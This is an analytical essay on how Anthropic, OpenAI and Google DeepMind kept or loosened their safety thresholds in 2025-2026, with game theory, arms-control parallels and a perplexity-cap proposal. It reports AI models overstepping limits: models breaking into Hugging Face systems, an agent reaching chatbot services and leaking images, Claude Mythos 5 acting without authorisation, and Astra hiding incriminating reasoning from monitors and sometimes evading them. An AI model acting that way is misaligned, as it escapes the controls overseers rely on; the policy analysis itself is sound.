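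Two weeks later, on 24 February, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the unilateral promise to pause and turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. In April, version 3.1 added that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate. Any company can already do that, so the addition doesn't help readers predict what Anthropic will do.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its tests had become too ambiguous to persuade others that a model was dangerous. Governments had moved slowly, in what it called "an anti-regulatory political climate". And a company acting alone could hardly meet the requirements at the higher levels. As an example, Anthropic quoted RAND's verdict that level 5, the top of RAND's security scale, was "currently not possible".

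The first two of these reasons concern how much the promise could achieve, and the third concerns how hard it would be to keep. None is a finding that the models were less dangerous than Anthropic had thought. If a company gives up a commitment because it has become too hard to keep, the commitment has not withstood pressure, even if the company gives it up early and in public. Anthropic's best reply is that a pause by one company may not make anyone safer if less careful developers carry on. Whether that is right depends on what those developers would do.

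The RAND example is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it concerns level 5, while Anthropic's recommendation for models that could help create new kinds of biological weapons would probably require only level 4. Level 4 would still be expensive, and Anthropic may be right that no company could afford it while competing with others that had not adopted it. But that argument is about cost, and the phrase "not possible" suggests an engineering obstacle.

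Anthropic also considered defining the level 4 and level 5 safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but it thought this would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. It deserves credit for rejecting this option, because outsiders would have found a loose definition harder to spot than a withdrawn promise. Greenblatt had accused the company of using roughly this kind of definition in the insider footnote.

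Version 3.0 replaced the promise with a requirement that Anthropic publish a roadmap of safety goals and publicly grade its own progress towards them. By 2 April, less than six weeks later, the company had launched the ambitious security research projects it had listed as a goal, and had replaced that goal with more detailed ones. It had also finished an internal report on how different rules for keeping user data could improve its safeguards. Public goals can evidently influence a company without binding it, at least when meeting them is far less disruptive than a halt. Anthropic says the old policy had a similar effect, because the need to comply with level 3 pushed it to build better filters for dangerous requests.

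Critics disagreed about how much had been lost. In their analysis for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic never clearly defined its level 4 standards. This makes the loss look smaller, because the company had promised to stop unless it met a standard it had not finished writing. But that promise still put some pressure on Anthropic to finish the standard, and version 3.0 removed that pressure too.

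Mowshowitz argued that openly withdrawing a promise is better than silently breaking it. That is right, because staff, customers and governments then know what they can no longer rely on and can compare the two texts. But silent breach is a low standard. Anthropic could also have kept the promise until a model required it to pause, then explained publicly why it would not. Everyone would then have seen the exact danger the company was accepting and what it would have lost by pausing. Instead, it changed the policy first, which asked people to judge the general case for pausing before there was a particular model to argue about.

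On LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, critics complained that Anthropic's staff had described the policy as binding. Strictly speaking, it never was, because the board could amend it, and Anthropic says it always planned the policy as "a living document". But the complaint is also about people's reliance on the policy. A company that pledges its reputation benefits only while people believe the pledge, and anyone who took a job at Anthropic because of the promise had relied on something that its board could vote away. If staff made the policy sound firmer than it was, the company got the benefits of a binding promise while remaining free to change it.

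*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic faced mounting criticism from the safety community, which it had once counted as its closest ally. Anthropic's withdrawal of the promise is unlikely to be the only cause. These critics are the audience most likely to penalize inconsistency, since they wanted the promise kept for its own sake, but their criticism had not made the company restore it by then.

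### A requirement with two readings

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as having High cyber capability. The framework required safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' wishes) before "large-scale internal deployment" of such models. A strict reader would apply this requirement to every model at the High level.

OpenAI's table setting out the requirement describes the danger that a model might evade the company's own controls if its hacking ability came "in conjunction with" an ability to carry out long tasks alone. A lenient reader could conclude that the safeguards are due only when a model has both abilities. OpenAI had set no capability threshold for working alone, because it thought the idea needed more research. Elsewhere, the framework mentions a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that reaches High in any category.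 This favours the strict reading, that hacking ability alone is enough, but the passage appears under the heading "Potential response".

The wording mattered in July, when OpenAI models in an internal hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had been monitoring its internal coding agents and its most advanced training runs, but not every run in which a model could use tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated what the escaped model could do. OpenAI later concluded from its own tests that the safeguards on its public products, which it had not switched on for the hacking test, would have prevented the breach.

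If the models had High cyber capability, as OpenAI's latest released model did, whether OpenAI broke its framework depends on whether a test counts as internal deployment, how big "large-scale" is and which reading of the autonomy clause is correct. OpenAI could answer each of these questions in its own favour with only slightly generous readings of the text. A Californian regulator would have to answer the same questions before it could impose a fine.

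OpenAI already knew enough to avoid this gap. It could have required itself to monitor any model with High cyber capability whenever the model can run code or reach the internet. After the breach, it adopted a similar rule. It now has to monitor all tool-using evaluations and trial-and-error training for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its best released model at the time. If the monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

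This rule is an if-then commitment with a fairly precise trigger and a definite response, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work. But halting one suspicious run is much less disruptive than halting a whole model, which probably makes the rule easier to keep.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

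OpenAI's framework required it to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it had specified suitable safeguards, and to protect the model adequately during development. The framework still lacked a standard for those safeguards.

Astra, OpenAI's next major model, approached the Critical level soon after the Hugging Face breach. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Either a long delay or a second breach would have been expensive.

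| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July and August | After the breach, it paused research runs in which its best models could execute code or use the internet, then let each kind of work resume under tighter controls. It also stopped one kind of training for two weeks. |
| 7 August | It announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, listed stricter controls and paused Astra work that did not meet them. |
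| 18 August | It announced that it would rewrite the framework. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. |
| 28 August | It restarted a large training run that it had paused earlier. |
| 1 September | It designated Astra as Critical and judged the safeguards good enough for release. |
| 3 September | It released Astra. |

OpenAI did not stop all development of Astra. On 7 August, it described its measures as steps "so that further development of this model happens safely". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, but the framework used the word "halt".

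OpenAI could defend this as compliance in two ways. First, its framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has "specified" suitable safeguards, and the company published a list of stricter controls on the same day as the warning. If that list counts as the specification, the requirement ended on the day it began. Second, the requirement may not yet have applied on 7 August, because OpenAI had said only that it couldn't rule out Critical capability. It would then have applied on 1 September, when OpenAI already considered its safeguards sufficient. On either defence, the firmest promise in OpenAI's framework did not require it to halt Astra for even a day. If both defences fail, OpenAI broke the promise, because some development continued throughout.

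The requirement for safeguards during development had more effect. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) cites the framework as the reason for protecting the model even inside the company. After the August warning, OpenAI extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It also encrypted saved copies of the model and required Astra to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. Workloads that didn't comply stayed paused until they did, and "a significant number" were still paused on 18 August. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra one evening and announced stricter rules the next day. A company with no framework might have taken some of these measures anyway, but the threshold at least gave OpenAI a reason to act quickly and a public justification for slowing its work.

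The most visible restraint, the two-week stop in training, resulted from the Hugging Face breach rather than the framework. OpenAI wrote that it paused that training after the incident to harden its systems. Without the breach, the framework might have led to tighter controls on Astra but no general stop in training.

OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because upcoming models called for a broader approach. Constantin summarises this as saying that the document no longer fits the systems the company builds. That may well be true, and everything OpenAI announced in August added requirements. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out in April 2025 that the company hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities, and by August OpenAI had had almost sixteen months to write the missing standard. It ended up deciding what the most dangerous category required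 while its most valuable unreleased model was in that category, and it released the model under the old thresholds before the rewrite was finished.

OpenAI's capacity to judge such cases was also in dispute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that in July, a few weeks before the Astra warning, the company had disbanded the team responsible for catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained.

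The evidence for release was substantial but mixed. OpenAI set traps in a simulated hacking test to see whether its models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. However, OpenAI also reported that Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating there. The monitors read that reasoning, so one of the main ways of checking Astra's behaviour had become less reliable. When researchers told Astra to evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

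Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the system card cautioning that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting. A model that misbehaves in 1 percent of cases, for example, would still get through 300 independent tests without a failure about one time in twenty. If millions of people used it, it would have far more than 300 opportunities to misbehave.

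OpenAI did reduce the danger in another way, by limiting who could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. It also accepted some harm to its product. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could wrongly interrupt customers' work, including work unrelated to security. The framework left OpenAI to judge whether all this "sufficiently" minimised the risk, and no result that the company published could have shown that it did not.

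### Pauses that no threshold required

Nolan reports that Anthropic had also paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks that summer after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. The model had concluded that it was in a simulation and still believed this after finding evidence that it was connected to the real internet.

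In September, OpenAI paused again. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a post in which the company said that it had paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models, and that this had hurt its competitive position. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed Anthropic's latest measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. It had also delayed the first stage of training for its next generation of models by six weeks.

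The reported reasons for these pauses differ. *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that draws on TechCrunch's reporting, states that OpenAI's September pause came after a series of security incidents. In one, an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's limits on internet access and reached public chatbot services, which led to a leak of users' images. Others involved unauthorised access to government websites. Anthropic said that no safety incident had caused its six-week delay.

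| Pause in 2026 | Main reason given | Written threshold behind it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks of training, summer | Breach of Hugging Face | None named |
| OpenAI, Astra work below the new security standard, from August | Astra might be Critical | Critical cyber capability |
| Anthropic, several weeks of training, summer | Two incidents | None named |
| OpenAI, training and evaluation of its strongest models, September | Security incidents | None named |
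| Anthropic, six-week delay to its next generation | Not an incident | None named |
| Anthropic, general release of new advanced models, November | Safeguards must keep up | None named |

Written rules might have required the later pauses anyway. OpenAI's framework said that if the company found "reasonable evidence" that its safeguards weren't working as expected, it would check the evidence and review whether they were sufficient. This clause didn't require it to stop training. But the framework also required adequate safeguards while a Critical model was in development, so a review that found serious gaps in the protection of an Astra-class model might have left OpenAI with little choice but to pause. The reports attribute the September pause to the incidents, however, and don't mention such a finding.

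Anthropic's case is clearer. On 10 November, the company determined that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, but the response listed in its policy did not include holding back releases. Amodei's essay groups the company's own steps under a heading that calls them voluntary, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses them under a similar heading. The pause became public just twenty days after the determination, so the threshold may have influenced it. If it did, the threshold served as a warning that made people reconsider, and the response promised in the policy had little to do with the pause.

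In November 2026, nine months after it withdrew its promise to pause, Anthropic held back models that its written policy would have let it release. Someone who prefers discretion could fairly say that the promise had never led the company to show this much restraint.

Nobody can plan around an ad hoc pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, welcomed the summer pauses but told Nolan that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Nolan also quotes a commentator known as Roon, who many people believe works at OpenAI and who hoped that companies would act next time "before there's any absurd loss of control events". A written threshold is supposed to make companies act before an accident gives them a reason to. Because Anthropic's release pause was voluntary, the company breaks no promise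 if it ends the pause early, narrows the meaning of "general release" or decides that the next model isn't advanced enough to count.

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each successive limit. OpenAI suggested tracking progress with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity would make a precise trigger, but according to 凤凰网, Pachocki conceded that different companies' scores are hard to compare and miss much of what a model gains from reasoning at length. OpenAI's published scores came from its internal code, so outsiders couldn't check them. The proposal didn't specify the exact thresholds.

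The cost of the late pauses is also hard to estimate. Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its pause, but one day's trading reflects many things, and Amodei's essay also called for legislation that might suit the company. If investors thought the pause was good for business, because it reduced the risk of a scandal or suggested that Anthropic's unreleased models were very powerful, it tested the company's resolve less than a pause that lowered the share price would have.

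### Why these cases are hard to read

Companies usually faced several pressures at once. In August 2026, OpenAI had a model near a written threshold and an embarrassing breach to explain, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had publicly asked the American government to help slow development. Any one of these alone might have made OpenAI hold back some work.

Suppose that someone begins by thinking it equally likely that written thresholds restrain companies and that only public alarm does. If thresholds work, the chance that OpenAI would hold back some work on Astra was perhaps 90 percent. If only alarm works, the chance was still high, perhaps 80 percent, because the breach had caused plenty of alarm. Learning that OpenAI did hold back should then raise this person's confidence in thresholds from 50 percent to only about 53:

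0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53

Without a breach or public alarm, the second figure might have been 20 percent, and the same restraint would have raised the person's confidence to about 82 percent. If a company delayed a profitable model in a month with no scandal, only because its policy required it, that would be much better evidence than anything that happened in 2026.

The loosened commitments are just as hard to interpret. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, the next thresholds were getting close, but it had also spent two years trying to write the higher levels, and hopes of American legislation had faded. Critics see a company escaping a burden, while Anthropic says it was correcting a plan that had not worked. Either explanation would lead us to expect a rewrite in early 2026, so the rewrite isn't evidence for one over the other. If the higher safeguards had turned out to be easy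 to implement, a company escaping a burden would have kept the promise, while one correcting a mistake might still have dropped it.

These cases also did not test the strictest kind of commitment, an exact trigger tied to an exact halt. The insider footnote was about a response rather than a trigger, OpenAI's cyber threshold contains words like "many" and "hardened", and Anthropic's doubling threshold has a number but no halt attached. OpenAI's trigger for self-improvement comes closest, but none of the cases involved it. The record of 2025 and 2026 therefore doesn't prove that precise thresholds fail or that they work.

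Anthropic in May 2025, OpenAI in August 2026 and Anthropic again in November 2026 all treated a threshold as met, or possibly met, when they could have argued that it was not. Their responses were more lenient. Anthropic's first response did not cover the insiders who were hardest to stop, OpenAI slowed down although its framework had mentioned a halt, and Anthropic's research threshold required projects but set no deadlines for them. Three cases at two companies are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. Declaring that a model may be dangerous makes a company look candid and advertises the model's capabilities, while the response costs money.

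The training pauses whose length companies disclosed were also short compared with the ones people worry about, lasting two weeks, "several weeks" or six weeks. In these cases, pausing was a fairly easy alternative to breaching or rewriting the policy. They don't show what a company would do if its policy required it to stop for a year.

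## Thresholds that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic and OpenAI each paused work unilaterally in 2026. Anthropic added another restraint on 30 November. It will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). A company can probably accept a two-week delay whatever its competitors do, but a year's delay could let a less careful developer take the lead. Some companies' policies therefore include competitor clauses, which make the company's safeguards depend on what other developers do.

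### Why a lone pause might not help

In February 2026, Anthropic used this worry to justify withdrawing its unilateral promise to pause. The danger to society comes from all developers together. If one stops while others continue with weak protections, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Economists call this a collective-action problem, because everyone might prefer that all developers held back, but any developer that holds back alone loses. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

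The argument against pausing while rivals continue is weaker when a company has a large lead. A company six months ahead of its rivals can pause for three months and still be ahead. The argument also depends on the pausing company being more careful than its rivals, and every company is inclined to believe that about itself.

Whether a rival's lax safeguards weaken the case for a developer's own also depends on the kind of danger. Someone who wants help making a virus will go to whichever capable model refuses least, so if one developer gives that help to anybody, another developer's filters achieve much less. But a company that runs a model that might act against its developers' wishes adds to the total risk even if a rival is already running one, so the rival's recklessness is no reason for the company to be reckless too. If each of the two models has an independent 1 percent chance of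 causing a catastrophe, the combined chance is almost 2 percent.

The main objection to competitor clauses is that every company can use them at once. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards weaken collectively over time. As an invented example, suppose one careless developer creates a 2 percent chance of catastrophe each year and four careful ones create almost none. Each careful company could drop an expensive safeguard and add 0.3 percentage points to the annual risk. Each could honestly report that it had barely changed the total, but together they would raise it to 3.2 percent. Even if the careless developer later reformed, the extra 1.2 points would remain until someone made the other four restore their safeguards.

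### What three companies wrote

When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this statement drew criticism. The framework itself is stricter than the statement suggests. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own safeguards only in that area, and only if it judges that doing so will not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support that claim.

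Staying above the weakest rival is a low bar, however. If safeguards could be scored out of 100, and five companies scored 90, 80, 70, 60 and 20, the top four could all drop to 21 and still meet that condition. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent this, and each company would apply it to its own small contribution. OpenAI also included no rule for raising its safeguards again if the rival improved. It can use the clause in every category it tracks, including AI self-improvement, where one careless company's risks add to another's.

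Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions in a second way, which has none of these conditions. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, using any public evidence of those companies' safeguards. OpenAI could therefore accept a weaker safeguard because of a rival without invoking the clause or announcing an adjustment.

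Anthropic's clauses work in the opposite direction. It promised little unconditionally, but more if rivals are far behind or well behaved. Two of the clauses apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

Google DeepMind's is the loosest of the three. The February 2025 version of its framework presented some protections as recommendations to the whole industry, because they benefit society much less if only some developers adopt them. It added that the company's own adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". For example, protecting a model's weights from theft achieves little if anyone can already download an equally capable model.

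| Clause | What the company must find out about rivals | Who judges | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, when it leads | "Clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Tightens: it delays work until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead ends |
| Anthropic, when rivals are careful | "Strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | The same two people | Tightens: it delays work until its protections match theirs |
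| Anthropic, when a rival finds a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and no dearer for Anthropic to adopt | The same two people | Tightens: it makes a "significant effort", with no duty to delay |
| OpenAI, when a rival is careless | Rigorous confirmation that a dangerous model lacks comparable safeguards | The advisory group recommends, the chief executive decides and the board can reverse the decision | Loosens, within limits |
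| Google DeepMind, when others don't follow | Whether other developers have adopted similar protections | Google DeepMind | Loosens, with no stated limit |

Neither of Anthropic's two duties to delay applies if even one careless competitor is close behind, because Anthropic is then neither clearly in the lead nor surrounded by careful rivals. This is also when people would most want somebody to slow down. When Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met its research threshold, it relied on models it expected to build, so it may well be about to have a highly capable one. But OpenAI has publicly said it aims to build automated AI researchers. Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, so the clause about leading probably requires nothing of it.

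Anthropic made it harder for itself to use rivals as an excuse. If it thinks the industry's models pose a high risk and goes ahead partly because others would create the risk anyway, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to press for regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also promised to acknowledge when its own models pose significant risks, even if they add little to the risk others create. OpenAI's clause requires it only to acknowledge that it has made an adjustment and to share information showing that its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's.

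Companies will find it easier to gather evidence for loosening than for tightening. A company can show that a rival's released model has weak safeguards by asking it dangerous questions and publishing the results. But it would need inside access to establish that a rival protects its weights well or monitors its unreleased models closely. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and still could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, and a competitor would get far less access. Anthropic hopes that developers will invest in "legible demonstrations" of their care, but its clause about careful rivals will rarely apply until they do.

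### How much trust it takes to hold back

Game theorists call this kind of problem an assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate if it is sure the other will. Suppose two companies have models approaching a dangerous threshold, and each can hold back or race. Each cell below lists the company's payoff first and its rival's second.

| | Rival holds | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
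| **Company races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both do best when both hold. But a company that holds alone gets nothing, while one that races is sure of at least 2. Let p be the chance that the rival holds. Holding is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which simplifies to p + 2. So the company should hold only if:

4p ≥ p + 2, or p ≥ 2/3

The race happens if each company thinks the chance of the other holding is less than two in three, even if neither is greedy or reckless.

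A vague line can push p below that level. Suppose the company is 90 percent sure that its rival intends to hold once a model crosses the line. If both are certain to read the line the same way, p is 0.9 and the company holds. If there is a 30 percent chance that the rival will read it more generously and see no crossing, p falls to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the company races. The rival can make the same calculation, and once it expects the company to race, it will race too, even if it reads the line strictly. A phrase like "significantly help" can therefore cause a race between two companies that both wanted to avoid one.

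Extra rivals have a similar effect. If one rival racing is enough to spoil the outcome, and each of four rivals independently has a 90 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all four hold back is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, which is too low.

The level of trust required also depends on the payoffs:

| Change to the game | Holding pays when p is at least |
|---|---|
| None | 2/3 |
| A lone holder gets 1 instead of 0 | 1/2 |
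| Both racing gives 1 each instead of 2 | 1/2 |
| A lone racer gets 3.5 instead of 3 | 4/5 |
| A lone racer gets 5 instead of 3 | Holding never pays |

The second row contains the best argument for a competitor clause. A company that may resume work when a rival races loses less by starting cautiously, so it needs less trust to start. But the clause can also do harm by lowering p. If rivals suspect that the company will invoke the clause on weak evidence, they will think the company less likely to hold, and a fall in p from 0.7 to 0.45 would more than cancel the benefit. A clause with a narrow trigger that rivals can check would keep most of the benefit and lower p much less.

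Public declarations don't solve the problem either. In this game, a company that intends to race gets 3 instead of 2 if its rival holds, so it has a reason to promise restraint whether or not it means to keep the promise. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out this difficulty in 1990. If a lone racer would get 5, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where trust can't help them and only a penalty for racing would. Nobody outside the companies knows which game they think they are playing.

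### What inspectors could and couldn't count

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Neither side trusted the other's word, so the negotiators defined what counted under the treaty and let each side check the other's compliance.

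The counting rules relied on what people could observe rather than on intentions. The range of a new type of ballistic missile was the greatest distance at which a country had tested it, and the range of a new type of cruise missile was the distance it could fly before running out of fuel. If a launcher had ever held or fired a banned missile, every launcher of that type counted as a launcher for banned missiles, so neither side could claim that a particular one had another purpose.

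Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each declared where their missiles were, then sent inspectors to check the other's declarations and watch the missiles being destroyed. For thirteen years, American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived outside one in Utah. Votkinsk made a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one, so the Americans installed an X-ray machine at the gate. This let them check what left the factory without going inside and learning how the Russians built the missiles.

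Precise definitions still left room for evasion. The INF treaty allowed a country to test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, accused Russia of exploiting this exception to develop the 9M729 cruise missile. He said Russia first tested it well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then below 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test looked permissible by itself, but by his account the two together allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia denied this and put the missile's range at 480 kilometres. It complained in turn that the US had installed launchers in Romania of a type that had fired cruise missiles from ships.

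Russia used the rule about ballistic missiles more openly. It tested the RS-26 once at about 5,800 kilometres, which made it a long-range missile outside the treaty, and then at about 2,000. According to the Pentagon, the new missile that Russia fired at Dnipro in 2024 was based on the RS-26.

The inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty, and in 2019 it withdrew. Still, for about three decades each government had some evidence for estimating p besides the other's assurances, and during the inspections that evidence was good. Inspectors will find AI models harder to count than missiles, because a company can copy a model in minutes and can't see all its abilities by looking at it. But rivals might use an arrangement like the one at the factory gate to check a number without learning each other's secrets.

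A credible system of shared safety rules would also make restraint easier. Anthropic's recommendations call for security strong enough to stop the most capable attackers not bound by such rules. Companies bound by them would not have to treat one another as likely thieves.

### OpenAI's proposal for a common limit

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits and called on every leading developer to make the same commitment. It argues that without shared rules, cautious developers would fall behind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI would prefer no superintelligence to one that causes people to lose control of the future. In its proposal, OpenAI also described competition as a source of progress and a protection against concentrated power, and noted that countries have a growing stake in having the most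 capable systems. Competition and these national interests would also make a limit hard to keep.

The proposal relies on a measure that OpenAI's chief scientist had put forward eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity. In the first and largest stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen:

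perplexity = exp(average of −ln q)

Here q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If q is always 1/8, the perplexity is 8, meaning the model's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores even though they help competitors see where the company stands. In an assurance game, a disclosure that could help competitors is better evidence of good faith than a declaration that gives up nothing. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) urged Anthropic and Google to do the same. It also quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to computing power as a measure, because developers are getting much more from the same amount of computing.

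A common objection to comparing perplexity scores is that companies split text into tokens differently, which changes the score. Suppose one model splits a word into two tokens and has a perplexity of 9 on each, while another splits it into four and has a perplexity of 3 on each. Both give the whole word a probability of 1 in 81, so they predict it equally well. Measuring perplexity per character of text removes the difference. The choice of text may also matter less than critics feared. Ivanov compared models on web text, code and miscellaneous writing in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* and found that the scores correlated strongly.

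A more serious problem is that perplexity doesn't reflect the improvements developers make after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's scores differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a far more capable model released almost three years later. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to go more than slightly beyond GPT-4's perplexity, GPT-5.2 might have been within the limit.

Ivanov estimated the size of this gap from 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on an index that combines many benchmarks rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52 percent of the progress would have continued under a cap on perplexity, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. An ability that would otherwise have arrived in one year would take a little under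 two. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to the leading companies' models. Under a cap, developers would put more effort into everything it did not restrict, so the real slowdown could be smaller.

A fixed perplexity limit already permits more capable models every year, so the companies would have to keep tightening it to hold capability steady. This complicates OpenAI's plan to loosen the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve.

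Companies might also cheat. Ivanov gives the example of a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, because Z does occur there, yet the model could be extremely capable. An inspector would notice that trick, but companies might find subtler ways to make a model look like a poor predictor. Russia's single long-range test of the RS-26 similarly moved a weapon out of a forbidden category without making it less useful. Companies usually want high scores on tests, so auditors have less practice at catching companies that want low ones.

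A perplexity score also doesn't show where the danger begins. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity. According to Constantin, OpenAI suggests that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is a sensible concern, but it makes monitoring the real trigger and perplexity only a stand-in for it. Companies could agree about a model's perplexity and still disagree about whether anyone can monitor it. OpenAI had already found that Astra was less likely than earlier models to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning.

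Constantin notes that OpenAI did not propose a value for the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or say what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. OpenAI had earlier called on governments to set shared safety bars for slowing or stopping development, which would at least give someone other than the companies a role. Competitors that privately agree to hold back products may also violate antitrust law, and Anthropic has asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination they allow.

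The companies could agree on how to check models before they agree on a limit. An inspector could visit each developer, run its latest pretrained model on newly written text on site, and take away only the score. The inspector would also need access to the company's training records to confirm that it was really using that model. Rivals would then know how close each of them was to any limit they might later set. In the game above, a company that wants to hold would find that knowledge more useful than another promise.

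## Fixed defaults, public exceptions and outside judges

Even when an inspector reports a trustworthy score, that doesn't settle what a company should do if the test didn't work as intended, or if halting as promised would do more harm than good. One answer is to set a default response and allow exceptions only in public. An escape clause is a written term that permits departure from a rule under stated conditions and with a stated penalty. Most of the theory about such clauses concerns how large the penalty should be.

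### What an exception should cost

The government in Kydland and Prescott's model did better by giving up its discretion over inflation. But a central bank that never departs from its rule may do too little in a severe slump. In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), the political economist Susanne Lohmann modelled a compromise. The government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and can overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty fixed in advance. With no penalty, the public expects the government to overrule the banker and inflation returns, but if overruling is impossible, nobody can make the bank respond to a disaster. Lohmann found that the best penalty is above zero but low enough that the government would still overrule the banker in a disaster.

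In ordinary times, the government in Lohmann's model leaves the banker alone because it would gain too little by interfering. In an extreme slump, the banker gives way just enough that overruling him is not worthwhile. The government therefore never uses its power to overrule, but having that power changes policy. A safety officer at an AI company might similarly read a borderline result generously to avoid a fight with the board. If a company has never recorded an exception, the reason may be a strong rule or a compliant officer.

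B. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner studied the same trade-off in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). A government that signs a trade agreement doesn't know which of its industries will later demand protection, or how strongly. If the agreement is rigid, the government may break it under pressure or refuse to sign it at all. An escape clause lets the government raise barriers temporarily, accept a penalty and then return to the agreement. The penalty must be large enough to stop governments from using the clause all the time, but small enough that they don't cheat instead.

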